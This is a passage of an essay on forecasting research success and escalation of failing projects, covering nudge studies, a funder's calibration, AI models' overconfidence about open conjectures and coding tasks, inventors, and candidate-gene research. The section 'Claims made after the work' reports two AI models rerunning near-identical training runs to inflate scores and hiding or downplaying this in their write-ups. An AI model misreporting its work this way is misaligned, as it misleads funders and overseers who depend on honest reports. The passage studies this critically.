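| Percentage-point rise in a desired behaviour, from nudges tested by two US nudge units | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Chance that a published psychology study would replicate | 54% | 32% |

In the fifth study, economists predicted how hard people would work at a dull typing task under different incentives. Delaying people's pay by two weeks reduced their scores by 25 points, out of about 2,000, but the economists had predicted a fall of 71.

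Errors of this size can greatly inflate a success estimate, as in the earlier charity appeal example. If a team recruits enough people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 5.0 percentage points, but the true rise is 1.6 points, its chance of a significant result is only about 15%.

In all three nudge studies, a rule that always predicted "no effect" had a lower average squared error than the scientists did. This is less damning than it sounds, because a rule that predicts zero for everything can't help anyone choose which nudge to test. The scientists' error also had two parts, a shared overestimate and variation between individual forecasts. For the flu messages, the average forecast was 2.4 vaccinations too high, about as far off as a forecast of zero. But individual forecasts varied so widely that their average squared error was 64, of which the shared overestimate accounts for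 only about 6. Combining the forecasts would have removed most of the rest.

Consulting more experts would have done little to improve the forecasts in the gym study, because nearly everyone was too optimistic in the same way. The average squared error was 6.0, and the shared overestimate accounts for about 5.4 of that. Experience helped only slightly, if at all. Among forecasters of the nudge-unit trials, those who had run more than five such trials still overestimated the effects by 2.2 percentage points, and the differences between them and less experienced forecasters were not statistically significant.

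These studies weaken the case that scientists overestimate results mainly because they are attached to their own work. Most of the forecasters had nothing to gain from a particular result, yet they were too optimistic about other people's experiments. They may still have been attached to their field more generally, since a behavioural scientist has some interest in believing that behavioural science works.

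### A funder with better calibration

Staff at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, can attach predictions to the grants they recommend, such as a 70% chance that the recipient will have staff in two more European countries by a certain date. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reported on 743 of these predictions that staff had scored as true or false.

| Stated chance | Predictions | Came true |
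|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 63% |

Each row of the table includes its upper limit, so a prediction of exactly 20% is in the 10–20% row. The predictions match the outcomes fairly closely, except for the eight above 90%.

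The Brier score was 0.217, which Prieto describes as modest. He attributes it mostly to good calibration, and thinks the staff had more room to improve at telling events that would happen from events that wouldn't. They usually spent only seconds or minutes on each prediction. Even so, the table implies an AUC of about 0.71, not far below the trial investigators' 0.76 for their main results. Lowering all of the investigators' forecasts by 16 percentage points would have given them a Brier score of about 0.22 too. The two groups seem to have known about as much as each other. The main difference was that the funder's staff weren't biased towards predicting success and seldom claimed to be nearly certain, with at most 7% of their predictions giving a probability of 90% or higher.

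Several things could explain why they did better. They were predicting other people's progress, although the social scientists were also predicting other people's results and still did poorly. Staff could see a chart comparing their past predictions with what had happened, whereas an investigator may run only a few trials in a decade and so have few predictions to check. And many predictions were about things like hiring or grant renewal, which are probably easier to judge than whether a treatment works.

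The comparison also favours the funder in some ways. Staff chose which predictions to make, and the person who made a prediction usually scored it as well, so they might have given themselves the benefit of the doubt when the outcome was unclear. Nobody had scored another 487 predictions that had come due, and those may have turned out differently. The record shows that people who make many checkable forecasts about research and other grants can be roughly calibrated, but it includes too few scientific results to show that this holds for them.

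### From single results to breakthroughs

None of these studies measured forecasts of whether a whole research programme would reach its goal. A trial tests one treatment, a nudge experiment may last a few weeks, and about three quarters of Open Philanthropy's predictions were for less than three years ahead. Recorded forecasts of more ambitious research are scarce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Predicting Progress* (2024) describes a pilot in which experts reviewed five life science proposals and forecast two milestones for each. Even when all ten outcomes are known, they will be too few to show much about calibration.

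Testing forecasts of long shots takes an especially large sample. Suppose a funder's staff say that each programme they back has a 10% chance of a breakthrough. If they were right, the chance of every programme failing would fall below 5% only after about 29 independent programmes. Someone would have to record all 29 estimates at the start and keep checking them against the results until the last programme ended.

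Without such a record, we have to guess how errors in forecasting single results apply to programmes with a low chance of success, and reasonable guesses give very different answers. The trial investigators' forecasts for their main results were 16 percentage points too high, which roughly doubled the odds. Suppose a programme's true chance of success is 2%. Its leaders would put the chance at 18% if they were also 16 points too high, but at about 4% if they doubled the odds. With the 4.8% stopping threshold from the bandit example, they would continue at the first estimate and stop at the second.

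Moderate errors can combine into a large one when a programme needs several things to go right. If a programme must pass four independent tests, and the team believes each has a 60% chance of success when the true chance is 43%, the team will estimate about a 13% chance of passing all four. The true chance is about 3.4%. The same error does little harm if one success out of four is enough, because the team would then estimate a 97% chance and the true chance would be about 89%.

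Some evidence suggests that forecasting errors grow with ambition, but it concerns costs. In a study of 26 military development programmes cited by Meadows and Marquis, those attempting small technological advances cost 1.4 times their estimates on average, those attempting medium advances 1.7 times, and those attempting large ones 3.4 times. Moore and Healy's theory also predicts overestimation when a task turns out harder than expected, which must often happen to people attempting something new.

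However, people who know they are attempting something unlikely to succeed may take the low odds into account, as X's fusion team seems to have done. And most forecasters of AI progress underestimated it, although they were predicting the progress of a whole field rather than the success of any one approach.

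## How accurately AI systems forecast their own research success

AI systems now choose research problems and attempt them with little help, which makes some forecasts much easier to check. A model can estimate its chances on a hundred problems, attempt them all, and have the results within weeks. We can then also test whether a single forecaster can rank its own projects by their chance of success, which the survey of trial investigators could not show.

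### A hundred conjectures

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested how well an AI system could predict its own success in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics that uses calculus to study curved shapes. They asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving in one or two focused sessions. They wanted half to be relatively unknown and half to be somewhat known to specialists. On August 12, 2026, the model estimated its chance of solving each conjecture. By September 1 it had attempted all 100, with several copies working in parallel. The team confirmed the model's solutions with Lean, a program that checks proofs.

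The main analysis excludes 13 conjectures. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, including two solutions the model itself had found while compiling the list. Three had no clear true-or-false answer. The wording of the other two omitted a condition, so the model had answered an easier question than mathematicians meant to ask.

For the remaining 87, the model's forecasts averaged 61.7%, which would mean about 54 successes. It resolved nine, or 10.3%.

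| Forecast | Conjectures | Average forecast | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 (0%) |

The AI system's forecasts of its own research success had a Brier score of 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always predicting a 50% chance. It overstated its odds of success about 14-fold, compared with roughly twofold for the trial investigators.

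The model was much better at ranking the conjectures than at estimating its chance of resolving each one. Its AUC was 0.714, not far below the investigators' 0.76. It resolved four of the 17 conjectures that it rated at 75% or more (23.5%) and five of the other 70 (7.1%), so its top choices succeeded 3.3 times as often. If an attempt was worth making only with at least a 10% chance of success, a mathematician who took the forecasts at face value would have tried all 87 conjectures. Trying only the 26 that the model rated at 70% or more would have produced six of the nine results. The other 61 had a success rate of only 5%.

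But nine successes are weak evidence for a ranking. If the forecasts had contained no information, at least four of the nine would still have ranked in the top 17 about 7% of the time. The successes were also related, since one line of argument settled three of them and another settled two. When Khaitan and colleagues allowed for related problems, the plausible range for the AUC was 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing.

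The recurring error was mistaking a plausible reduction for a proof. A reduction replaces a question with another one whose answer would settle it. The model's most confident forecast, at 90%, was for a conjecture about the index of a particular surface, which is roughly the number of independent ways to deform the surface so that its area shrinks. The model reduced the conjecture to a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove. It reduced another conjecture, rated at 85%, to the signs of two explicit quantities, but that conjecture also stayed open. A reduction can make success look likely even when the remaining step contains most of the difficulty.

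### How much of the gap comes from the design

The 51-point gap is a poor guide to how much the model overestimates its chances in general, because the model kept only conjectures that it rated at 50% or more. Since 10% of those succeeded, the gap had to be at least 40 points.

In an invented example, a model has a 10% chance of resolving each of 1,000 conjectures. It rates 900 of them at 5% and the other 100 at 55%, so its average forecast is exactly right. If we test only the 100 that it rated at 55%, it resolves about ten and appears to overestimate its chances by 45 percentage points. This is the effect of selecting overestimated projects that was described earlier. The 55% forecasts are still badly wrong, but the error comes from noise in the model's estimates rather than from overall optimism.

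The request for a hundred conjectures may have contributed to the overestimates. If the model ran out of conjectures that it would otherwise have rated at 50% or higher, it could fill the list only by raising its ratings of others to 50% or slightly above. Nearly half of the 87 conjectures were in the lowest band.

Models also overestimate their chances when tasks are chosen without regard to the forecasts. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) drew 100 tasks at random from a collection of difficult programming tasks. After a model had done each task, another copy of it inspected the finished work and estimated the chance that it was correct.

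| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Forecasts made before the work began were also too high, and Gemini's averaged 99%. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that every model tested also overestimated its success rate on 1,140 shorter programming tasks. The Claude models seemed to get less overconfident with each version, but the GPT and Llama models did not. The tasks were easier and the models older than in the geometry study, so we can't use these results to work out how much of the 51 points came from selection.

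Kaddour and colleagues also collected estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each job, when a user might want to stop a failing attempt. Confidence usually fell during the job. Claude's average dropped from 58% to 17%, below its actual success rate. But confidence fell by similar amounts on jobs that succeeded and jobs that failed, and Claude's fell slightly further on the ones it got right. A rule that stopped work whenever confidence dropped would have ended many attempts that would have succeeded, as well as failing ones.

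Another problem with the geometry study is that it didn't fix the amount of effort. The model forecast its chances for one or two focused sessions, but the attempts spanned almost three weeks, and Khaitan and colleagues don't specify how much computing or how many attempts each conjecture received. If most conjectures got more than two sessions, the forecasts were even worse than they look. If some got less, the model may have failed on those for lack of time. If the promising conjectures got more effort, that could explain part of the ranking's accuracy, so the study doesn't establish that following the ranking would save computing.

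The model also lacked a good base rate. An earlier AI-assisted search covered 700 problems labelled "open" in a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and produced 13 results. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading this as a success rate of 13 in 700, because some of the 13 were solutions the search had found in the literature, and nobody had independently checked that all 700 problems were open. Any such figure also goes out of date quickly, since each new model may solve problems that the last one could not.

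Khaitan and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. No repeat with a newer model seems to have appeared by early December 2026. A repeat would avoid the main difficulties if researchers fixed the list of problems in advance, collected forecasts for all of them, and gave each problem the same budget.

### Predicting experiments

Unlike a proof attempt, which succeeds or fails, most experiments produce a measurement. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) built agents that write algorithms for finding short recurring patterns in DNA. Before writing each new version, an agent had to record a predicted range for the algorithm's test score. After the test, the agent compared the score with its prediction and planned its next change.

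Smith tried several variants of this procedure, with ten runs of each. In the five variants that kept the predictions, scores fell within the predicted range 32% to 61% of the time. The ranges had no stated probability, so these percentages can't show how miscalibrated the agents were. But in four of the five variants, most of the scores outside the range were below it, so the agents expected better results than they got.

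The agents could read the record of their earlier predictions, but they did not get better at predicting over a run. The variant that left out the comparison between prediction and result had the lowest figure, 32%, so the comparison may have helped a little. Removing the predictions altogether did not make the algorithms worse.

Building on earlier attempts wasn't always worthwhile either. Agents that followed the full procedure reached an average best score of 0.803, while the expected best score from 15 independent attempts by the same model was 0.846, with about an eighth of the computation. However, agents that received little more than the problem and their last attempt averaged 0.891, so the problem seems to have been the elaborate procedure rather than building on earlier attempts. Smith used one model, GLM-4.7, which was not among the strongest available.

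*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 405 questions about the results of recent studies in physics, chemistry and biology. The models answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly. Human experts, each working in their own subfield, answered about 20% correctly.

The experts were better than the models at judging which of their predictions to trust. Both rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without doing the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated least feasible and about 80% of the time on those they rated most feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. The models' accuracy did rise with the experts' ratings, so the questions differed in how predictable they were, but the models' own ratings didn't reflect those differences.

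The experts' overall accuracy was about 20%, so they can have given the top rating to at most a quarter of the questions. They knew the answers to a small share of the questions and recognised which ones those were. This skill would help a laboratory decide which experiments it can skip, but it differs from knowing how likely an approach is to work. The models tested could not search the web, and they included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

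### Claims made after the work

A team deciding whether to continue also depends on honest reports of what has worked so far. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a new way of training AI models. Their target was the improvement that human researchers had achieved with a method neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15% of that improvement, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved none of it.

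Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. When progress stalled, the models repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also overstated how new the methods were.

The models' recorded reasoning shows that both recognised that the repeats would falsely raise their scores, so this isn't the same as overestimating the odds. Such an inflated report could mislead a funder even if the model's private estimate was accurate.

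Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, still fell short, although they had probably seen the human method in their training data. Fable 5.1 began to implement it but gave up after several negative experiments. It abandoned an approach known to work, which is the opposite of persisting too long.

AI systems can be much more reliable when they report on finished work than when they forecast their own success. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an AI system that attempted 33 open mathematical problems, most of them from researchers at ETH Zurich. In the 21 expert reviews that came back, no reviewer found a claimed solution to the stated problem to be false, although two answers solved an easier version. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, whereas a training method's score depends partly on luck.

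### What carries over to human researchers

These models overestimated their chances even though they had no salary or reputation to lose and had not spent years on a problem, so overestimation doesn't require career pressure or years of prior work. The causes may still differ in people. Models may pick up human optimism from the writing they are trained on, and their training may also reward answers that sound confident.

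The results also don't show how large human errors are. Khaitan and colleagues remark that mathematicians are fairly miscalibrated about open problems too, and often spend years on them without success, but they didn't collect any mathematicians' forecasts. SciPredict did compare models with human experts and found similar accuracy but very different calibration, so the experts' calibration could not have been inferred from the models'.

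A failed attempt at a conjecture also takes a model only some computing, while it may take a mathematician several years. A 10% success rate could therefore be well above the level at which the model should stop, but well below that level for the mathematician. A rare success can also be valuable. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) asked a GPT-5 agent to improve on existing methods in five areas of AI research. The agent succeeded in only one of 15 runs, and they list overconfidence in weak hypotheses among its recurring faults, but in the successful run it beat the human researchers' published solution.

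These forecasts may affect people most directly when they ask a model which project to pursue. The geometry study suggests that a general-purpose model's ranking could help them choose, and a model trained specifically to compare research ideas might do better. But a researcher would be unwise to decide how long to keep trying an idea based on a model's estimate that it has a 60% chance of success.

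## Whether overestimates cause the persistence

Trial investigators, social scientists and AI systems have overestimated their chances of success, but this doesn't show that they would have stopped sooner with better estimates. Few researchers have measured both what people believe about their chances and whether they continue, and those who have mostly studied inventors, entrepreneurs and students rather than research programmes.

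### Inventors who kept going

Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza (2007), in *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit*, surveyed independent inventors whom experts had advised to give up. Of these, 29% kept spending money on the invention and 51% kept spending time on it. The inventors had good reason to take the advice seriously. According to *Ideas Aren't Everything*, an article in The Long and Short that discusses the survey, only 7% of inventions reach the market and 60% of those lose money, so fewer than three in 100 pay off.

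After the advice, optimists spent more than two and a half times as much as pessimists. Past spending also mattered, as inventors who had already spent $10,000 went on to spend about another $10,000. People who blame overestimated odds can therefore cite this survey, as can people who blame sunk costs.

Neither result establishes a cause. The survey measured general optimism, which was higher among inventors than in the general population, rather than inventors' estimates of a particular invention's chances. An optimist might spend more because she overrates her invention or because setbacks discourage her less. An inventor who has spent $10,000 may be richer than one who has spent $500, or have an invention that costs more to develop. In either case, her next expenses would probably be larger even if she ignored sunk costs.

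At least 22% of the inventors kept putting in time but no money. Some of them may have enjoyed the work enough to carry on regardless of its commercial prospects.

In *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?*, Adomdza studied inventors who had sought advice from a Canadian agency. He found that an illusion of control, an exaggerated sense of one's influence over events, also affected their decisions. The more time inventors had spent on an invention, the more likely they were to discount the experts' advice. Past effort may therefore keep people going partly by making them less willing to lower their estimates after bad news.

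Discouragement can also prolong work without making anyone more hopeful. Michaelis, Spivack and colleagues find in *I'll Prove You Wrong!* (2026) that many entrepreneurs become more determined to continue when investors, relatives or mentors doubt them. A person who wants to prove a critic wrong may continue at odds she would otherwise have considered too low.

### Slow learning from failure

Later work suggests that optimists also respond less to failure. In *Failing to Learn from Failure*, Amore, Garofalo and Martin-Sanchez (2021) gave 205 entrepreneurs negative feedback on their performance in a laboratory task. The more optimistic ones were less likely to lower their expectations, and lowered them by less. In the bandit model, people who give failures half their proper weight take twice as long to stop, so slow learning could matter as much as a high initial estimate.

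The same researchers found that optimism was associated with a gap between what companies put into innovation and what they got out of it. According to a summary by Bocconi University, innovation was more effective where people tended to revise their expectations downward. But companies with weak results might have had optimistic leaders for other reasons, and the laboratory task concerned expectations, not the decision to abandon a venture.

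People may even see failure as a reason to expect success. Kellogg Insight's *Why We Shouldn't Romanticize Failure* describes experiments by Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and colleagues, who concluded that people overestimate how much others learn and grow from failing. Failure does sometimes help. The article mentions scientists who narrowly missed an important grant and later had more professional success than those who narrowly won one. But a team that treats every failed experiment as a valuable lesson may not lower its estimate of its chances as it should.

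### Keeping a failing product

*Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) reports an experiment on whether beliefs or personal involvement make managers keep failing products. Participants read about a company considering whether to spend $2.5 million launching an improved valve for large trucks. An analyst's report predicted a profit. Some decided whether to launch the valve, knowing that success would probably put them on the fast track to senior management. Those who chose to launch it became the product's manager. Others only gave anonymous opinions to a boss, who made the decision.

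Participants then learned that the valve's market share in its first two years was well below the forecast because of a production problem that nobody could correct. The analyst's new figures showed that the company would do better by withdrawing the valve and selling the equipment. Researchers had previously given the figures from a similar exercise to 20 academic experts, and all of them chose to stop. Biyalogorsky and colleagues analysed 130 participants who had launched the valve or had thought well enough of it that they presumably would have launched it. Of these, 68 decided to keep it.

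The experiment tested three paths to that decision:

- A manager recognises that the news is bad but continues anyway, because she launched the product and doesn't want to reverse herself.
- Having launched the product makes her interpret the bad news too favourably, and she continues because she still expects it to succeed.
- Her good first opinion of the product makes her interpret the news too favourably, whether or not she was the one who launched it.

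To tell these apart, Biyalogorsky and colleagues asked participants for the valve's expected value and its chance of making money, at the start and again after the bad news. When they left beliefs out of the analysis, the odds of keeping the valve were about 2.3 times as high for the more involved participants. When they controlled for people's updated beliefs, the effect of involvement was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12), while the beliefs strongly predicted the decision. They concluded that escalation doesn't require involvement and that people's favourable initial beliefs drove it.

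The figures are less decisive than that, because the estimated effect was only borderline significant before the adjustment and less precise after it. The estimate itself barely changed, and the more involved participants still had about 2.2 times the odds of keeping the valve. The margin of error runs from odds about a fifth lower to odds six times as high. The researchers also found no sign that involvement changed how people revised their beliefs. If involvement matters, it probably acts directly on the decision, but 130 people were too few to show how strongly.

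There is better evidence that first opinions distorted later ones. Participants who had started with a higher opinion of the valve rated its disappointing market share more favourably, even after the researchers accounted for the news they had received and what they had expected of market share. Participants also tended to give less importance to factors with bad news and more to factors with good news, although the analyst had said that market share accounted for 70% of the valve's financial success and the later news gave no reason to revise that figure. Those whose rating of market share fell by three points on a nine-point scale gave it about seven fewer points of importance out of 100 than those whose rating had not changed.

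However, participants reported their updated beliefs after they had made their decision. Someone who had kept the valve for another reason might have claimed to expect more from it to make the choice look sensible. Biyalogorsky and colleagues reply that the more involved participants didn't report higher updated beliefs than the others. That suggests the more involved participants weren't justifying their choices more than the others were, but people with little involvement can also justify a choice they have just made.

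About two thirds of the participants were MBA students and the rest were midlevel managers on an executive course. In a similar exercise, 66% of 41 senior managers stopped, compared with 60% of 20 people from this study's pool, so students may not be unusual in how they respond. But none of these people had spent years on the valve or would lose a job if the project closed. Even the less involved participants weren't fully detached. When the researchers asked a separate group how committed and responsible they felt, those in the less involved role averaged 5.1 out of 9, compared with 7.2 in the more involved role.

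The exercise therefore can't show how much careers and past work matter in a real laboratory. It may also understate the harm from inflated beliefs, since an analyst had already worked out the odds and the resale value, and a research team rarely has either.

### How much delay an overestimate could cause

None of these studies shows how many years an overestimate adds to a research programme, but the bandit model can give a rough illustration. In that model, the delay in stopping equals the average wait for a good approach's first breakthrough, multiplied by the natural logarithm of the factor by which the team inflates the odds.

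The table applies this to the forecasts by clinical trial investigators and to an AI system's forecasts about open conjectures.

| Believed and true chance | Odds inflated by | Delay as a multiple of the average wait | Delay if the average wait is 5 years | Delay if it is 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59.6% and 43.3% (trial investigators) | 1.9 times | 0.66 | 3.3 years | 13 years |
| 61.7% and 10.3% (AI system) | 14 times | 2.6 | 13 years | 53 years |

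These aren't predictions for real programmes, because they treat errors about single trials and conjectures as if they were errors about a whole approach, and assume that the team has everything else right. The AI system's error also partly reflects how it selected the conjectures. Even the trial investigators' figure is uncertain, because a sample of 104 trials is compatible with anything from about 0.3 to 1.1 average waits.

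A lower stopping threshold could cause as long a delay as an overestimate. In the bandit model, halving the threshold odds has the same effect as doubling the starting odds. In the earlier drug company example, a manager who gained $10 million from keeping a project going had a threshold of 15% instead of 25%. In the model, that difference would delay stopping by 0.64 of an average wait, almost exactly as long as the delay from the trial investigators' overestimate.

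### Candidate genes for depression

Inflated estimates and private incentives are also hard to tell apart in real programmes, such as the search for "candidate genes" that make people prone to depression. Twin studies suggest genetic differences account for about 37% of the variation in who becomes depressed. In the 1990s, researchers hoped a few common gene variants would explain much of this. They chose genes that seemed biologically relevant, such as SLC6A4, which helps transport the brain chemical serotonin, and tested whether particular variants were more common in depressed people.

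Early studies reported promising links, but attempts to repeat them had mixed results. In 2003, Avshalom Caspi and colleagues proposed that the serotonin gene mattered mainly in combination with stress. People with a short version of it were up to twice as likely as others to become depressed after stressful events or childhood abuse, but without such stress their risk was similar. Other papers had cited the 2003 paper more than 3,800 times by October 2015, according to *Citation bias and selective focus on positive findings* (de Vries, Roest and colleagues, 2016). Two reviews that pooled the later studies found no effect in 2009, but others found one in 2011 and 2014.

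Meanwhile, geneticists had begun to search the whole genome in much larger samples instead of choosing genes in advance. In 2015, one such study linked two locations in the genome to depression, and in 2018 another found 44 variants, each with a very small effect.

In March 2019, Border, Johnson and colleagues published *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, which tested 18 genes that had each been studied at least ten times in connection with depression, using samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. As a set, the 18 genes were no more closely associated with depression than other genes, and the team found no clear evidence that any of them influenced depression in combination with stress. *Major Depressive Disorder*, a review of the biology of the illness, counts more than 1,500 studies of over 200 candidate genes.

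#### Hopeful outsiders

Some evidence suggests that overestimated odds kept this work going. Matthew Keller, the senior author of the 2019 test, said in CU Boulder's *Do ‘depression genes’ exist?* (2019) that geneticists had known for years that the approach was flawed, but that "hopeful researchers in other fields", including psychology, had continued to publish. *How genome-wide association studies (GWAS) made traditional candidate gene studies obsolete* (Duncan, Ostacher and Ballon, 2019) also describes a widespread belief that nearly all candidate-gene hypotheses about psychiatric disorders were wrong.

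Outsiders saw a misleading selection of the evidence. De Vries and colleagues examined 73 studies of the serotonin gene, stress and depression. Of these, 24 had positive results, 38 had negative results and the rest were unclear. The positive studies received 68% of the citations from papers outside this group, but 48% of those from within it. The famous 2003 paper accounts for much of the imbalance, and without it the positive studies' share of outside citations falls to 45%. Of the 38 negative studies, 22 had abstracts that were at least partly positive. Negative studies with a fully positive abstract received about twice as many outside citations, on average, as those that reported their negative result plainly.

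A reader who knew about all 73 studies could still have overestimated the chances of success. If the gene had no effect and every study had reported its planned analysis honestly, only about two of the 73 should have found a significant result in the expected direction. Selective publication and flexible analysis can produce many more such results, but someone who trusted the literature would have seen the 24 positive results as strong support for an effect. Unlike in the basic bandit model, a hopeless approach could appear to succeed, and these false successes kept restoring people's confidence.

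Researchers also revised the hypothesis when it failed. *Measurement Error Cannot Account for Failed Replications of Historic Candidate Gene-by-Environment Hypotheses* (2019), a reply by the same team to its critics, traces the changes. In the 1990s, researchers expected the genes to have substantial effects by themselves, and in the 2000s they expected those effects to depend on stress. By 2019, critics were suggesting that different kinds of stress had opposite effects, or that the large studies had measured stress too crudely. To test the second suggestion, the team simulated extremely crude measures, in which only 16% of the variation was genuine. Even with these measures, the chance of detecting an effect that was modest by the standards of candidate-gene research would have been over 90%.

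#### Results that were easy to publish

Career incentives could explain much of the same record even if researchers judged their chances of success fairly accurately. They needed publishable results, whether or not the approach would ever explain depression. Border and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies from 2000 to 2009 that looked for combined effects of genes and environment. The median study had 345 participants. Of the new findings, 96% were statistically significant, compared with only 27% of attempts to replicate earlier findings.

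Such studies had almost no chance of detecting effects of the size geneticists later found. Researchers would need about 34,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the strongest variant in the 2018 study. With 345 people, the chance is about 6%, barely more than the 5% chance of a false positive when there is no effect. A researcher could therefore have correctly predicted that her next study would produce a publishable result while knowing that the result would probably be false.

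Geneticists also needed to publish, but many gave up on candidate genes earlier than psychologists did, which fits the idea that beliefs explain the difference. However, geneticists also had better alternatives. A geneticist could join a project with hundreds of thousands of DNA samples, while a psychologist with a few hundred carefully interviewed volunteers probably had less to gain by switching.

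#### When it was reasonable to continue

For part of this period, the work was a sensible gamble. Depression is common and disabling, testing one gene was relatively cheap, and researchers couldn't yet afford to search the whole genome. Border and colleagues call the best-known candidate genes defensible targets, given what psychiatric geneticists understood in the 1990s and early 2000s.

That defence weakened as whole-genome methods improved. *The serotonin transporter gene and depression*, a review written when those methods had begun to explain other common diseases, judged it "unlikely" that the gene played a major role. The odds that the candidate genes mattered were falling while the value of the best alternative was rising, and both were reasons to stop. Someone could still have pointed out that whole-genome studies had found little for depression specifically, but that was hard to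 argue after the successes of 2015 and 2018.

Some candidate-gene research continued after the 2019 test. *Ditching candidate gene association studies* reports that a search for COMT, one of the 18 genes, found 269 publications from 2020, though these covered all topics, not just depression. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between FoxO1, A2M, and TGF-β1, Environmental Factors, and Major Depressive Disorder*, looked for links between major depression and three genes that were not among the 18. Papers can take years to produce, so some of this work probably began before the 2019 test was published.

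#### The missing forecasts

Nobody seems to have recorded how likely these researchers thought they were to succeed. Keller remembers hopeful colleagues, and a reviewer wrote "unlikely", but neither gave a probability. To judge whether overestimates prolonged the work, we would need forecasts from 2003, 2009 and 2015 of whether the link between the serotonin gene and stress would hold up in a sample of, say, 30,000 people. We would need them from researchers who continued, researchers who left and the funders.

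We would also need to know how likely the researchers thought they were to publish their next study. If those who continued thought the link was likely to hold up, that would suggest they were overestimating its chances. If they thought it was unlikely to hold up but expected to publish anyway, career incentives would better explain why they continued.

### Separating belief from incentive

*Equity stakes and exit* (Elfenbein, Knott and Croson, 2017) recorded such forecasts in a laboratory experiment. Participants had to work out from noisy results whether they had a high-profit or a low-profit company. Everyone saw the same kind of information and earned money for accurate estimates. One group, the "entrepreneurs", also received the company's profits and decided when to close it. The other, the "advisors", recommended when to close it but had no stake in its profits.

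When the company had low profits, the advisors recommended closing it at nearly the best time, on average, while the entrepreneurs closed it too late. The entrepreneurs responded to good news about as much as the advisors did, but less to bad news. They also wanted to be more certain that the company was unprofitable before closing it. Even so, their decisions were nearly optimal given their beliefs, so most of the delay seems to have come from their inflated estimates.

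The experiment is good evidence that overestimates can prolong a failing venture. But the entrepreneurs were more optimistic only because they had a stake in the company, so incentives were the underlying cause. Studying either their beliefs or their stakes alone would have given only part of the explanation. People who were overconfident about their knowledge were also more likely to keep a low-profit company to the end, whereas overconfidence made no difference among Åstebro's inventors.

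Unlike the advisors, the entrepreneurs both received the profits and made the decision, so Elfenbein and colleagues can't tell whether money or control distorted the entrepreneurs' beliefs. No one in the experiment had a career or years of work at risk.

A large funder could run a similar test on real projects. At the halfway review, it would privately tell a randomly chosen half of the teams how often comparable projects had succeeded. It would also select half of all the teams in a separate random draw and promise them a year of funding for new work if they stopped. Before and after these steps, each team's leader would confidentially estimate the project's chance of success, with a reward for accuracy, and state the lowest chance at which she would continue.

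If overestimates are the main reason projects run too long, the success rates should lower the leaders' estimates and lead more of them to stop. If careers are the main reason, the promise of funding should lead more of them to stop even if their estimates stay the same. If the promise also lowers their estimates, as the laboratory experiment suggests it might, then insecure funding helps inflate them. The funder couldn't reasonably waste a team's money to test for sunk costs, but it could compare teams that had suffered accidental setbacks, like the chance delays in drug trials.

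If 30% of teams normally stop at the review, the test would need about 700 teams to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40% from either measure. To find out whether the additional teams were right to stop, the funder would also have to pay for some of their projects, chosen at random, to continue. That would work for drug trials or product development, but so few breakthrough programmes succeed that even 700 of them might not show whether stopping had been a mistake.

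## Correcting the estimates

A funder can try to correct project leaders' estimates by telling them how often comparable projects succeed, but that rate can vary greatly depending on which projects the funder counts as comparable. Other corrections use the forecaster's own record, several people's forecasts or a statistical rule. All of these corrections depend on finished cases, which are scarcest in research aimed at breakthroughs.

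### Starting from the base rate

To take what Kahneman calls the outside view, a forecaster picks a comparison class of finished projects that resemble the current one. The forecaster starts with the success rate of that class and adjusts it for evidence about the current project, which is easiest to do in odds.

In an invented example, a team gives its approach a 50% chance of success, partly because a pilot experiment went well. Of 100 comparable approaches, 10 reached their goal, so the starting odds of success are 1 to 9. Six of the 10 successes had good pilots (60%), as did 18 of the 90 failures (20%). A good pilot is three times as common among successes, so it triples the odds to 3 to 9, or a 25% chance.

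The team can check this by looking only at the 24 approaches with good pilots. Six of them succeeded, which is again 25%. But if the team starts from this 25% and then triples the odds because its own pilot went well, it counts the pilot twice and gets back to 50%. In the bandit example, where a good approach produces a breakthrough every five years on average, an estimate of 50% instead of 25% would keep a failing team going five and a half years longer.

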